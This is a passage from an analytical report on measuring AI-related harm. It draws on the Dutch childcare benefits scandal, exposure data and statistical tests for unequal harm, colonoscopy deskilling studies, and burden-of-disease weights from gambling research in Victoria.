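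The case often comes up in discussions of AI because the tax office used a risk-scoring model to look for fraud. The office stopped using the model in 2020 (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Statistics Netherlands (CBS) later compared parents affected by the scandal with other childcare benefit claimants in *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (CBS, 2022). With income and several other characteristics held constant, applicants of Turkish or Surinamese origin had about nine times the odds of being affected compared with applicants of Dutch origin. CBS thinks this pattern reflects the risk model. The pattern is strong evidence that the burden fell unequally, but weaker evidence about the model, because officials could have produced the same pattern by choosing whole groups to investigate.

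A score could bring a family under suspicion, but rules and officials determined much of what happened next. CBS describes an "all-or-nothing" approach, under which the benefits office, Toeslagen, reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution. Officials also investigated parents in groups, which exposed innocent people to intensive checks. They refused suitable payment plans to parents they judged guilty of intent or gross negligence. Toeslagen's examples of undue repayment, in its *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, include parents whose benefit it stopped during a group investigation before anyone had assessed the evidence. Parliament also played a part, and the House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), paid particular attention to its role.

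This is shared causation on a large scale. A parent with a missing signature would have owed far less without the all-or-nothing rule, even if the model had stayed the same. Without the model, officials applying the same rules would have investigated partly different families and ruined them in the same way. Removing either would have prevented a lot of harm, so the shares of the model, the rules and the officials could well add up to more than 100%. Calculating the model's share would require knowing how each family came under investigation, and CBS did not have that information. A record of the scandal should therefore list the model as one of several causes.

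Even the number of families is uncertain. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised 43,753 of them as affected, according to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026)). In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal emails, reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received compensation were not really victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). If that is right and all of them are among the 43,753, fewer than 24,000 recognised parents were victims. But the figures may also leave out some victims, because parents who missed the deadline at the end of 2023 are mostly absent and about 2,500 objections concerned whether a parent was affected.

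The debts ranged widely, and CBS gives €1,500 and €50,000 as examples of what the office might reclaim. One mother in The Hague had to repay €40,000 within two years, became depressed and went four months without contact with her son after the authorities took him into care. DutchNews.nl reports that marriages broke up and people lost their homes, but gives no number for either, so a diagram of this pathway would have to label lost homes as unmeasured.

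Compensation is a poor substitute for the missing figures. It includes 25% of the amount a parent lost and €500 for each half-year the problems lasted, but every parent the authorities recognise is supposed to receive at least €30,000 in total. About 61% of the assessed parents got no more than that minimum, so the payments differ little between a family with a small debt and one with a debt several times larger.

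The scheme also contains stopping rules. The half-years run from the first bad news about the benefit until the decision on the parent's case, and parents have to claim further damage separately. A March 2026 government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes a threshold for those claims. If a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over one or two years, or the office quickly reversed its demand, the standardised routes no longer presume further damage, but the parent can still submit additional evidence. This threshold is sensible because it changes who has to prove the harm without declaring small cases harmless.

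Redress has become part of the pathway from error to harm. The government promised it in 2020, but a committee found in *Minder beloven, meer doen* that it was not keeping the promise well enough. The authorities had completed 57,479 assessments by the end of 2024 and 69,218 a year later, when about 360 parents were still waiting. But unresolved objections rose from 8,587 to 8,703 over the same year, even though officials dealt with almost 5,600. The ministry hoped to clear the objections to assessments by the end of 2026, more than twenty years after the first wrongful demands.

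Redress could itself cause further harm. Parents who applied for it could pause payments on their debts, and some still owed a large sum when the pause ended. In answers to the Tweede Kamer in 2026, the government accepted that this could cause stress, but denied that it had taken parents by surprise.

### Children taken into care

The most serious harm people associate with the scandal is the removal of children from their families. The independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025) gives two totals. CBS counted 2,090 children from affected families between January 2015 and June 2022, including only those for whom a court had imposed a protection measure and who also received residential or foster care. The justice ministry's lists contain 3,532 children, covering every child for whom a judge had authorised a placement, including placements with the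 other parent. Neither total covers placements that parents accepted "voluntarily" because officials threatened to go to court. Of the 2,090 children CBS counted, 645 were still living away from their parents or guardians at the end of June 2022, according to NL Times' *Far more children taken from homes of victims in tax office benefits* (2022).

These counts of harm in affected families don't show how many placements the scandal caused. The ministry's lists include neither the date of the placement nor that of the wrongful demand, so they can't even show that the harm came after the demand.

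The 2022 CBS study tried to determine whether the scandal caused court-ordered protection measures or only preceded them. It grouped supervision orders and transfers of guardianship into one outcome because the data did not allow a separate test for placements. The researchers first compared affected families with all other families who had claimed childcare benefit. In the three years after the first wrongful correction, about 4% of affected families had a protection measure, compared with 1% of the others. An evaluator who stopped there would attribute the whole difference of three percentage points to the scandal, or about 123 of the 4,100 affected families in the main analysis.

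But affected families were more often poor and more often had a single parent, and they had more protection measures before the scandal reached them. CBS therefore paired each affected family with an unaffected one of the same origin and with the same number of children. Within those limits, it chose the family with the most similar estimated probability of becoming a victim, based on ten characteristics such as income, household type and use of mental health care. It then compared how much the rate had changed in each group. Its regression gives these figures:

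| | Year before | Any time in the three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected families | 2.6% | 4.0% | +1.4 points |
| Similar unaffected families | 2.7% | 4.0% | +1.3 points |

The scandal's estimated effect is 0.1 percentage points, or about four families. This is the difference between the change in the top row and the change among similar families who received no wrongful demand. The rate in the top row rose by half, but part of that rise comes from counting over three years instead of one, and the similar families had almost the same rise.

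The estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.6 points, which gives a 95% range from about 1.1 points below zero to 1.3 points above. At the upper end, the scandal would have led to protection measures in about 50 more of the 4,100 families, and in more than 550 if the same rate applied to all 43,753 recognised parents. CBS's original heading for this result said that being a victim does not raise the chance of a protection measure, which does not follow from these numbers. In January 2023, CBS kept the numbers but corrected the heading to say that it had found no evidence of an increase on average, as the justice inspectorate explains in *Addendum bij brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2023).

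Several features of the data could also hide a real effect. CBS did not know how much each family owed, so averaging across all debts could hide a severe effect of very large ones. It used the date of the first wrongful correction in the tax office's records, but the family may have had to start paying much later. The comparison families were those the authorities had not registered as victims by July 2022, when the register held just over 25,000 people. If the comparison group included some of the roughly 18,000 parents recognised since then, the study was partly comparing victims with other victims and understated the difference.

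The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, by contrast, concluded that in almost all the families it had spoken to, the scandal had damaged family life so badly that a child ended up in care. It based this on formal sessions with 35 children and 64 parents and on case files. Many of the families had lived quietly before the demands arrived. The justice inspectorate also reconstructed the experiences of twenty families in *Het kind van de rekening*. Unlike comparisons of rates, such work can show how a debt leads, through stress, conflict and lost jobs, to a child being placed in care.

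The accounts given to the committee can't show how often the scandal led to children being placed outside the home. If it had caused nearly all the placements in affected families, those families should have had many more protection measures than similar families, and CBS found no such gap. The people who spoke to the committee may have been hit unusually hard. Debts may also have turned supervision orders into placements, which the CBS study could not have detected because this would separate children from their parents without changing the number of families under a protection measure.

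In June 2025 the government acknowledged that children had suffered from both the scandal and the care orders that followed (Government of the Netherlands' *Government acknowledges additional suffering of children placed in care* (2025)). The scandal probably caused some of the placements, but the number is unknown, so the figures of 2,090 and 3,532 are best recorded as placements among affected families. To estimate how many the scandal caused, researchers would need at least the date of each placement, the date each family had to start paying, and the size of its debt.

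## Collecting data on who is exposed and for how long

CBS could compare families affected by the Dutch scandal with others because its registers cover every family that claimed childcare benefit, including those who never complained. Evaluators of AI more often start from complaints or incident reports, which can't give a rate of harm by themselves because, as Mengesha and colleagues warned, they combine three things:

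reports = decisions × harms per decision × share of harms reported.

A change in any one of them could double the reports, as Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out, and the changes can also work in opposite directions. Suppose the benefits agency runs system B for two years. In the second year it decides more claims and makes fewer mistakes, and a new online form makes complaining easier:

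| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 100,000 | 160,000 |
| Wrongful cut-offs per claim | 1% | 0.5% |
| People wrongly cut off | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of them who complain | 10% | 25% |
| Complaints | 100 | 200 |

Complaints double although the risk halves and fewer people are harmed. Dividing by the number of claims doesn't fix this, because complaints per claim still rise from 0.10% to 0.125%. The agency also needs to know what share of harmed people complain. It can estimate this by rechecking a random sample of stopped payments, including those nobody complained about. If it stopped 8,000 payments in the second year and caseworkers recheck 500 of them, they should find about 50 that were wrongly stopped. That would put the total number harmed between roughly 590 and 1,010 people, which is precise enough to show that the doubling in complaints is misleading.

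Self-driving cars are the main exception to the lack of exposure data, according to Santoro, because US regulators can observe both crashes and miles driven. In hiring, almost every Fortune 500 company uses software to track applicants, but nobody counts the hiring decisions that AI influences. Hospitals could measure exposure in several ways. Suppose 1,000 hospital stays involve AI, and each stay includes 200 model outputs and five recommendations that a doctor responds to. If ten patients suffer harm, the rate is 1% per stay, 0.2% per recommendation and 0.005% per output. A supplier would probably prefer to publish the rate per output because it is the lowest. For lasting harm, people are usually the best unit, since many decisions about one person can lead to a single loss, such as the loss of a home.

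### What each source of data misses

No single source covers exposure, harm and time together.

| Source | What it covers well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Number and timing of uses, model version | Non-users, and events after the session ends |
| Surveys | Users and non-users from the same population | AI that people don't know about, exact amounts of use |
| Linked public records | Lasting outcomes, such as evictions, for nearly everyone | Whether AI played a part, very recent events |
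| Complaints | Harms that nobody thought to look for | People who don't complain or don't know whom to blame |

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* compares research based on platform logs to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Developers' figures on users in distress, such as OpenAI's, also leave out non-users. Surveys can include them, but people misjudge how much time they spend online. The paper also found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

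Detailed public records can be slow to appear. US mortgage data include each applicant's race, sex and age and the lender's decision, but the government publishes them with a two-year lag (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, 2025). Complaints arrive sooner, but *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many complaint systems deal with cases one at a time and never combine them, so nobody looks for a pattern.

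The agency would learn most by joining its decision log to court records of evictions. The log supplies the denominator and the date of each decision, and the court records show evictions whether or not anyone complained. The joined data would still miss tenants who leave before their landlord goes to court.

### Personal and ambient exposure

Counting exposed people requires a definition of exposure. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* borrows a distinction from air pollution research between *ambient* exposure, the concentration of a pollutant in the shared air, and *personal* exposure, the amount one person takes in. Personal exposure to AI comes from choosing to use it, for instance by asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from the algorithms that institutions and platforms run, such as those that rank search results or decide who waits longest in an emergency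 department, and it reaches people who have never used a chatbot. System B creates ambient exposure for everyone whose claim it decides, but many of them would answer no to the survey question "Do you use AI?" and be counted as unexposed.

The paper illustrates personal exposure with a 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Use for health, which included symptom checkers and fitness apps, was 17% overall. It was 30% among Black adults, 16% among white adults and 9% among Hispanic adults, though these groups were small. An evaluator who studies harmful health advice therefore shouldn't use the 57% as a denominator. To measure ambient exposure, the evaluator instead has to ask institutions which decisions they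 automate and when they started.

One person's exposure can also change another's. A platform that learns from its users' collective behaviour may show people different posts because of what their friends clicked on. This breaks the *stable unit treatment value assumption* behind standard trials, which requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome and that everyone treated gets the same treatment. Chatbots also break the second requirement, because they adapt to each user.

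A trial that randomises individuals can greatly overstate the benefit of a tool once everyone uses it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and employers have time for 100 interviews, so each applicant has a 10% chance. A researcher gives half of them a chatbot that writes better applications. The chatbot group gets 70 interviews (14%) and the others get 30 (6%), a benefit of eight percentage points. But if all 1,000 applicants had the chatbot, there would still be only 100 interviews, and the average benefit would be zero. The chatbot group's extra interviews in the trial came from the other group. Randomising whole towns instead of individuals would come closer to measuring the effect of general use, because most applicants would then compete with people in the same group.

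### Testing for unequal harm as reports arrive

Complaints can be informative without a total number of decisions if the question is whether one group suffers more than others. The method proposed by Dai and colleagues needs only each group's share of the people subject to the system and its share of the reports. The evaluator chooses a factor β and tests, for each group, whether

share of reports > β × share of population.

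Suppose single parents are 10% of benefit claimants. With β = 1.5, the test is whether they file more than 15% of complaints.

The difficulty is that an evaluator will want to check after every new complaint, and an ordinary significance test gives a false alarm sooner or later if someone repeats it often enough. One of the paper's solutions works like a series of bets that the group is over-represented. The evaluator starts with one imaginary unit of money and, after each report, multiplies it by

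1 + λ × (x − β × share of population),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a complaint from a single parent multiplies the money by 1.425, and any other complaint multiplies it by 0.925. If single parents really file 15% of complaints or fewer, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 units is at most 10%, however often the evaluator looks. An evaluator who watches ten groups at once can raise the bar to 100 units, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 10%. If single parents file 40% of complaints, their total would typically reach 100 after about 50 complaints. The paper's version also adjusts λ as reports come in.

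An alarm means that the group is over-represented among reports, possibly because its members complain more readily. Let b be the group's number of reports per harm, divided by the average for the population. The group's risk is then at least β/b times the average. In the paper's example, a group has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports and files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, so its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If b were 1.75, the group's risk might be no higher than average. The agency can't determine b from complaints alone, but its recheck of stopped payments could help to estimate it. The test also raises no alarm when a system harms every group equally, even if the harm is severe.

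Dai and colleagues replayed US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β = 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. This is encouraging, although they already knew which side effect to look for. They also simulated complaints from people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, and looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy debt-to-income ratios. With β = 1.2, the betting test needed 403 to 638 complaints on average, depending on who complained, and the first group it flagged had about 1.7 times the average risk. With β = 1.8, it needed thousands of complaints. A quicker test did worse in one simulation, where the people with the weakest finances complained most. The groups it flagged had, on average, only 1.05 times the normal risk. Small groups take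 longer to detect than large ones with the same relative risk, so even a long period without a flag is weak evidence that a small minority is safe.

### Designs for harms that last

A complaint records one moment, so measuring lasting harm requires studying the same people, or comparable people, over time. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* recommends three study designs.

A *cohort study* recruits people before the harm occurs, records their exposure and follows them. The paper sketches one on chatbots and depression. Researchers would enrol 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis, track their chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. This would establish that the use came before the depression, which a single survey can't do. But teenagers prone to depression may seek out chatbots, and the developer may replace the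 model during the study. The paper reports that nobody has yet set up a long-term cohort linking AI use to health outcomes.

*Before-and-after studies* use a change that the affected people didn't choose, such as a new law or a stricter safety filter. They are more convincing with a comparison group that the change didn't reach, like the unaffected families in the CBS study. Software updates often reach every user on the same day, which makes such a group hard to find. A developer could create one with little effort by releasing the update region by region.

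In *target trial emulation*, researchers write down the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who may enter, what each group does and when follow-up starts. They then apply those rules to existing records. Much of the benefit comes from setting the starting date correctly. Suppose 1,000 teenagers start using a companion chatbot, and 200 quit within three months while the other 800 stay for at least a year. Of those who quit, 100 become depressed, as do 40 of those who stay. If the researchers count only those who stay as users, 5% of users become depressed, compared with 8% of non-users. A trial would count everyone from the day they started, which gives 14%. Following the trial's rules avoids this mistake, but it doesn't make the teenagers who start using chatbots similar to those who don't.

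### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

An AI tool can cause harm without making an error if people lose a skill by relying on it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer.

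*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study covered only examinations done without AI, in roughly the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

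| | Examinations | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less attentive without it.

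The bottom row shows how interference between patients could bias a trial's result. The AI seems to raise detection by 2.9 points when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but detection with AI is 3.1 points lower than in the months before, though that difference could be chance. If the tool made doctors worse at detection when they worked without it, the trial's control group would no longer represent ordinary care, and part of the apparent benefit would come from harm to the control patients.

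The fall may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that workload could explain it, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore also have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear from the study whether all the later patients were randomised, and that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

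The separate results for male and female doctors also call for caution. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women so much more, and an unusually high rate in the first three months, followed by a return to normal, would produce the same pattern. The study's biggest weakness is probably that it had no comparison centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway.

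How much harm such a fall would do is also uncertain. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, was almost the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). The missed growths may therefore have been mostly low-risk, but the numbers are too small to rule out that many advanced ones were missed too.

Two other studies found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before the AI period and 30.0% after it. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall to about 23%.

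This doesn't refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues note that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so the effect could be real but temporary. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones inattentive doctors miss.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the Polish conditions, because the Japanese hospital it studied installed AI in only half its examination rooms and used both sets of rooms for three years. Detection without AI didn't decline over that time, but doctors may have improved with practice, which could hide a loss of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, notes that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive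 cancers significantly more often without AI, and that the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. But doctors seldom overlook an invasive cancer, so the gap may have more to do with which patients were in each group.

Together, the studies make a temporary decline plausible but unconfirmed, and give little support to a permanent one. The Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating in their published reply to several letters, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). Van de Sande and colleagues had proposed that hospitals track doctors' performance with and without AI as separate indicators. That would be worth doing whatever caused the Polish decline, because a single combined rate would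 hide a loss of unaided skill until the tool broke down.

### How long to follow people, and what to do when they drop out

Budzyń and colleagues kept their periods to three months so that the doctors' skills would have little time to change for other reasons, but this meant they couldn't learn whether the decline lasted. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, by contrast, the less experienced doctors were on average almost two years past their first study examination by the last phase, so ordinary practice could have offset a loss of skill.

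Follow-up should last long enough to capture the slowest harm that could still change the decision. System B's errors take nine months to correct, and a landlord might need another six to evict a tenant, so the agency would have to follow people for at least 15 months. Interviews at one, three, nine and 15 months would show when each harm begins and ends, which a single interview at the end would not. The evaluator should set the follow-up period before seeing any results. *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes measuring the probability that a patient encounter involving AI leads to an outcome of at least a given severity within a given time, with both the severity and the time fixed in advance.

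Some harms take so long to appear that researchers measure a proxy instead. For example, a missed adenoma may take years to become a cancer, so they use the adenoma detection rate. This is reasonable for unaided doctors, but AI could weaken the link between detection rate and cancer by adding mostly tiny growths to the total. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

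Longer studies lose more participants, and the losses are rarely random. In the Norwegian study, only 46.7% of patients returned the questionnaire about their experience, so the researchers left pain out of their analysis. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, down from about 70 to 100 in each earlier phase. In a study of system B, the people who lost their homes would be the hardest to reach.

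Suppose the agency tries to contact all 1,000 people whom B wrongly cut off. Of the 600 who reply, 80 have lost their homes, or 13%. Reporting 13% for the whole group would mean assuming that the other 400 lost their homes at the same rate. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 400 did, to 48%, if all of them did. This range is too wide to be much use. The agency can narrow it by choosing 100 of the 400 at random and making a serious effort to find them through relatives, shelters and court records. If 30 of those 100 have lost their homes, the best estimate for all 400 is 120, which brings the total to 200 people, or 20%.

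## Adding up severity and duration with burden-of-disease methods

Once the benefits agency knows how many people system B harmed and for how long, it still has losses that it can't add up. A thousand people went without income for nine months, and 200 of them lost their homes. Burden-of-disease studies put losses as different as a stroke and a year of depression into one unit by measuring them all in time. One *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is the loss of one year of healthy life. The total for a condition is

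DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived in a worse state × severity weight).

The *severity weight* runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss). A year in a state with a weight of 0.2 counts as the loss of a fifth of a year, so someone who lives in that state for five years loses as much as someone who dies one year early. The Global Burden of Disease study, which began in the early 1990s, uses this unit, the disability-adjusted life year, to compare illnesses around the world. For harms that aren't illnesses, "weighted person-years" is a more accurate name.

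### Where severity weights come from

Most weights come from *direct elicitation*, in which people judge a description of life in a given state. In a *time trade-off*, a rater imagines living in that state for ten years and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is nine, the rater would give up one year in ten to avoid the state, so the weight is 0.1. Researchers may also ask raters to place the state on a scale from 0 to 100, next to illnesses with known weights, or to read descriptions of two states and pick the worse state.

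In *indirect elicitation*, researchers give a general health questionnaire to people with and without the harm, rather than asking anyone to judge it. They convert the answers into a score on which 1 is full health. The harm's weight is the difference between the two groups' average scores, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

Raters may exaggerate the severity of a state that carries a stigma or that they have never experienced. A questionnaire avoids this problem but detects only the losses its questions cover, and most health questionnaires have no question about eviction.

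### The burden of systems A and B

Suppose raters give a weight of 0.1 to living without benefits and 0.2 to living without a home, and people who lose a home take two years to find another. These weights are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost income | 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 4 | 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 75 |
| Lost homes | 0 | 200 × 2 × 0.2 = 80 |
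| Total (weighted person-years) | 4 | 155 |

The two systems have the same error rate, but B does almost 40 times as much harm. Each year lost to an early death would count in full, so if one of the people B cut off died 40 years early as a result, that alone would add 40 person-years, ten times A's total. Simple addition may be wrong for people who have both harms at once, so their harm needs a separate calculation.

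Because the weights are uncertain, the agency should check whether different ones would change its decision. With w for the weight of lost income and v for the weight of a lost home, the totals are

A = 40w and B = 750w + 400v.

B's total is larger for any positive weights, so the agency can reject B without agreeing on the weights. The size of the harm is much less certain, since B's total is 35 if w is 0.02 and v is 0.05, but 425 if w is 0.3 and v is 0.5.

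Weights matter more when each system is worse in a different way. Suppose system C wrongly cuts off 10,000 people a year but corrects every case in eight weeks (0.15 of a year), too quickly for anyone to lose a home. Its total is 1,500w, or 150 with the original weights, so it does about as much harm as B while making ten times as many errors. B is worse than C only if v is more than 1.875 times w. The agency therefore only needs to know whether a year without a home is more than about twice as bad as a year without income. Raters can probably judge that more reliably than they can assign a number to either state.

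### New cases and current cases

These totals count *new cases*, meaning everyone a system wrongly cuts off in one year, and include the harm those people suffer in later years. A count of *current cases* covers the harm people suffer during a given year, whenever it began.

The two methods can differ a lot when a system starts or stops. If B's errors are spread evenly over its first year, only 47 of the 75 person-years from lost income fall within that year, because many people are still waiting for a correction when the year ends. Few of the lost homes would be counted that year, since evictions take months. If the agency then switched B off, the count of new cases in the second year would drop to zero, but the count of current cases would include the other 28 person-years of lost income and a growing number of people without homes. When a system has run unchanged for several years, both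 methods give the same annual total.

An agency deciding whether to use a system should count new cases, because those are the harms its decision can prevent. Current cases are more useful for planning services such as emergency housing. Adding the two would count some of the harm twice.

### Gambling in Victoria

The closest precedent for using this method on a diffuse social harm is its application to gambling in the Australian state of Victoria. Gambling is legal there, and most gamblers have no serious problem. The harm ranges from smaller savings to broken marriages, and often involves no single event that anyone would report. Much of the possible harm from chatbots and social media feeds has the same form.

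*Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016) found that about half the burden fell on low-risk gamblers. *A population-level metric for gambling-related harm* (Browne, Greer and colleagues, 2017) put the total at 101,675 years, using weights of 0.13 for low-risk gamblers, 0.29 for moderate-risk gamblers and 0.44 for problem gamblers.

Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2017) obtained such weights in *What is the harm?*, starting from a survey in which 3,076 gamblers and 2,129 people affected by someone else's gambling had ticked which of 73 listed harms they had experienced. A computer program turned the answers of 798 of these people into short first-person descriptions. Then 786 members of the public and 51 experts who work with gamblers rated the descriptions using a time trade-off and a visual scale.

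The researchers matched the ratings to scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a nine-question test that asks, for instance, whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, 3 to 7 moderate risk, and 8 or more problem gambling. The benefits agency could follow the same steps with the people B cut off, using their own accounts of what happened to them.

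The reason for the large low-risk share is simple arithmetic. The table applies the weights to survey figures for 2014:

| Group | Adults per 1,000 | Weight | Burden per 1,000 adults | Share of burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 89 | 0.13 | 11.6 | 50% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 28 | 0.29 | 8.1 | 35% |
| Problem gamblers | 8 | 0.44 | 3.5 | 15% |

A problem gambler loses more than three times as much as a low-risk gambler, but there are eleven times as many low-risk gamblers.

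This count covers current cases and leaves out early deaths because the researchers had no reliable figures for how many deaths gambling causes. It also misses some persistent harm, because a former gambler scores zero on a test of current gambling. In interviews for the 2016 report, people described "legacy" harms that occurred long after they had stopped gambling.

### The critics' replies

Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that studies like these misclassify some low-risk gamblers, confuse gambling behaviour with harm, and set the threshold for harm too low. They added that yes-or-no checklists understate how often problem gamblers suffer each harm. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2022), in *Opportunity cost and gambling*, repeated the argument that many of the harms low-risk gamblers report most often are only time or money they could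 have spent on something else. For example, someone who ticks "reduction of my savings" may have spent the money on an evening they enjoyed.

Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling problems*, replied that the raters had judged whole descriptions and were free to ignore anything they considered trivial. This answers the complaint about the checklist well, but it assumes that the raters judged mild cases accurately. The researchers accept that the weights may be too high for other reasons. Many problem gamblers also drink heavily or have a mental illness, and people may blame gambling for troubles it didn't cause.

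The critics' objection applies more strongly to studies without any severity weights. For each of six areas of life, *National burden of gambling in Japan* (Hwang, So and colleagues, 2024) counted the people who had experienced at least one harm. In five of the six areas, over 60% of these people were low-risk gamblers or had no sign of a gambling problem. But a person whose savings had shrunk counted as much as one with far worse financial harm. A systematic review, *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?*, found that the most severe harms were most common among problem gamblers, and suggested scoring severity as well as counting harms.

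Such counts also depend on where researchers draw the line between harm and no harm. According to *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (2021), asking which group accounts for most cases makes sense only for a discrete outcome, such as an act of violence. A burden calculation doesn't need this line because it gives trivial harms a weight close to zero. But when millions of people experience a trivial harm, a tiny error in its weight can change the total a lot.

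### How far the weights moved

Two later studies used indirect elicitation. *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (2022) compared the health scores of 2,603 Australian gamblers and adjusted for drinking, smoking, drug use and diagnosed mental disorders. *The association between health-related quality of life and problem gambling severity* (2024) used data from the Health Survey for England and also adjusted for other conditions.

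| Group | Raters' judgement (2017) | Australian health scores (2022) | English health scores (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

None of the English weights was statistically significant, nor was the Australian weight for low-risk gamblers. But these weights are so much lower that they change the result. Using the Australian health scores and the 2014 population reduces the burden from 23.2 to 2.7 person-years per 1,000 adults, and low-risk gamblers' share of it from 50% to 17%.

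The Australian study's own total for Victoria was about 19,700 years, compared with the original 101,675. Even that is probably too high, because the calculation mistakenly multiplies the percentage of gamblers who fall into each risk group by a population that includes people who don't gamble.

Adjusting for other conditions explains only a small part of the fall. The Australian weights were 0.007, 0.066 and 0.137 when adjusted for characteristics such as age and income but not for other conditions. Most of the fall seems to come from asking gamblers about their own health instead of asking raters to judge a description.

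The lower weights may be too low. The Australian questionnaire included questions about pain and physical functioning, which even severe gambling problems may not affect, but none about money. According to the study, its weights are not directly comparable in size with those from raters. The true loss for problem gamblers may well lie between the two estimates.

Browne, Tulloch and colleagues (2025), in *The social costs of gambling to Victoria, 2023*, tried to combine the two methods. They scored gamblers by how many of ten harms they reported and used health scores to work out how the loss grows with each additional harm. They then scaled up the whole curve so that its top matched the weight of 0.45 that raters gave the most severe cases. Reporting one harm got a weight of 0.10, and the total came to 73,170 years. With the old weights for each risk group, the total would have been 91,240.

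Most of the new total depends on the scaling. Without it, the same calculation gives about 25,000 years. The 0.45 is an average of six results that range from 0.28 to 0.58. The scaling also assumes that health questionnaires understate mild and severe harm by the same proportion, which nobody has shown.

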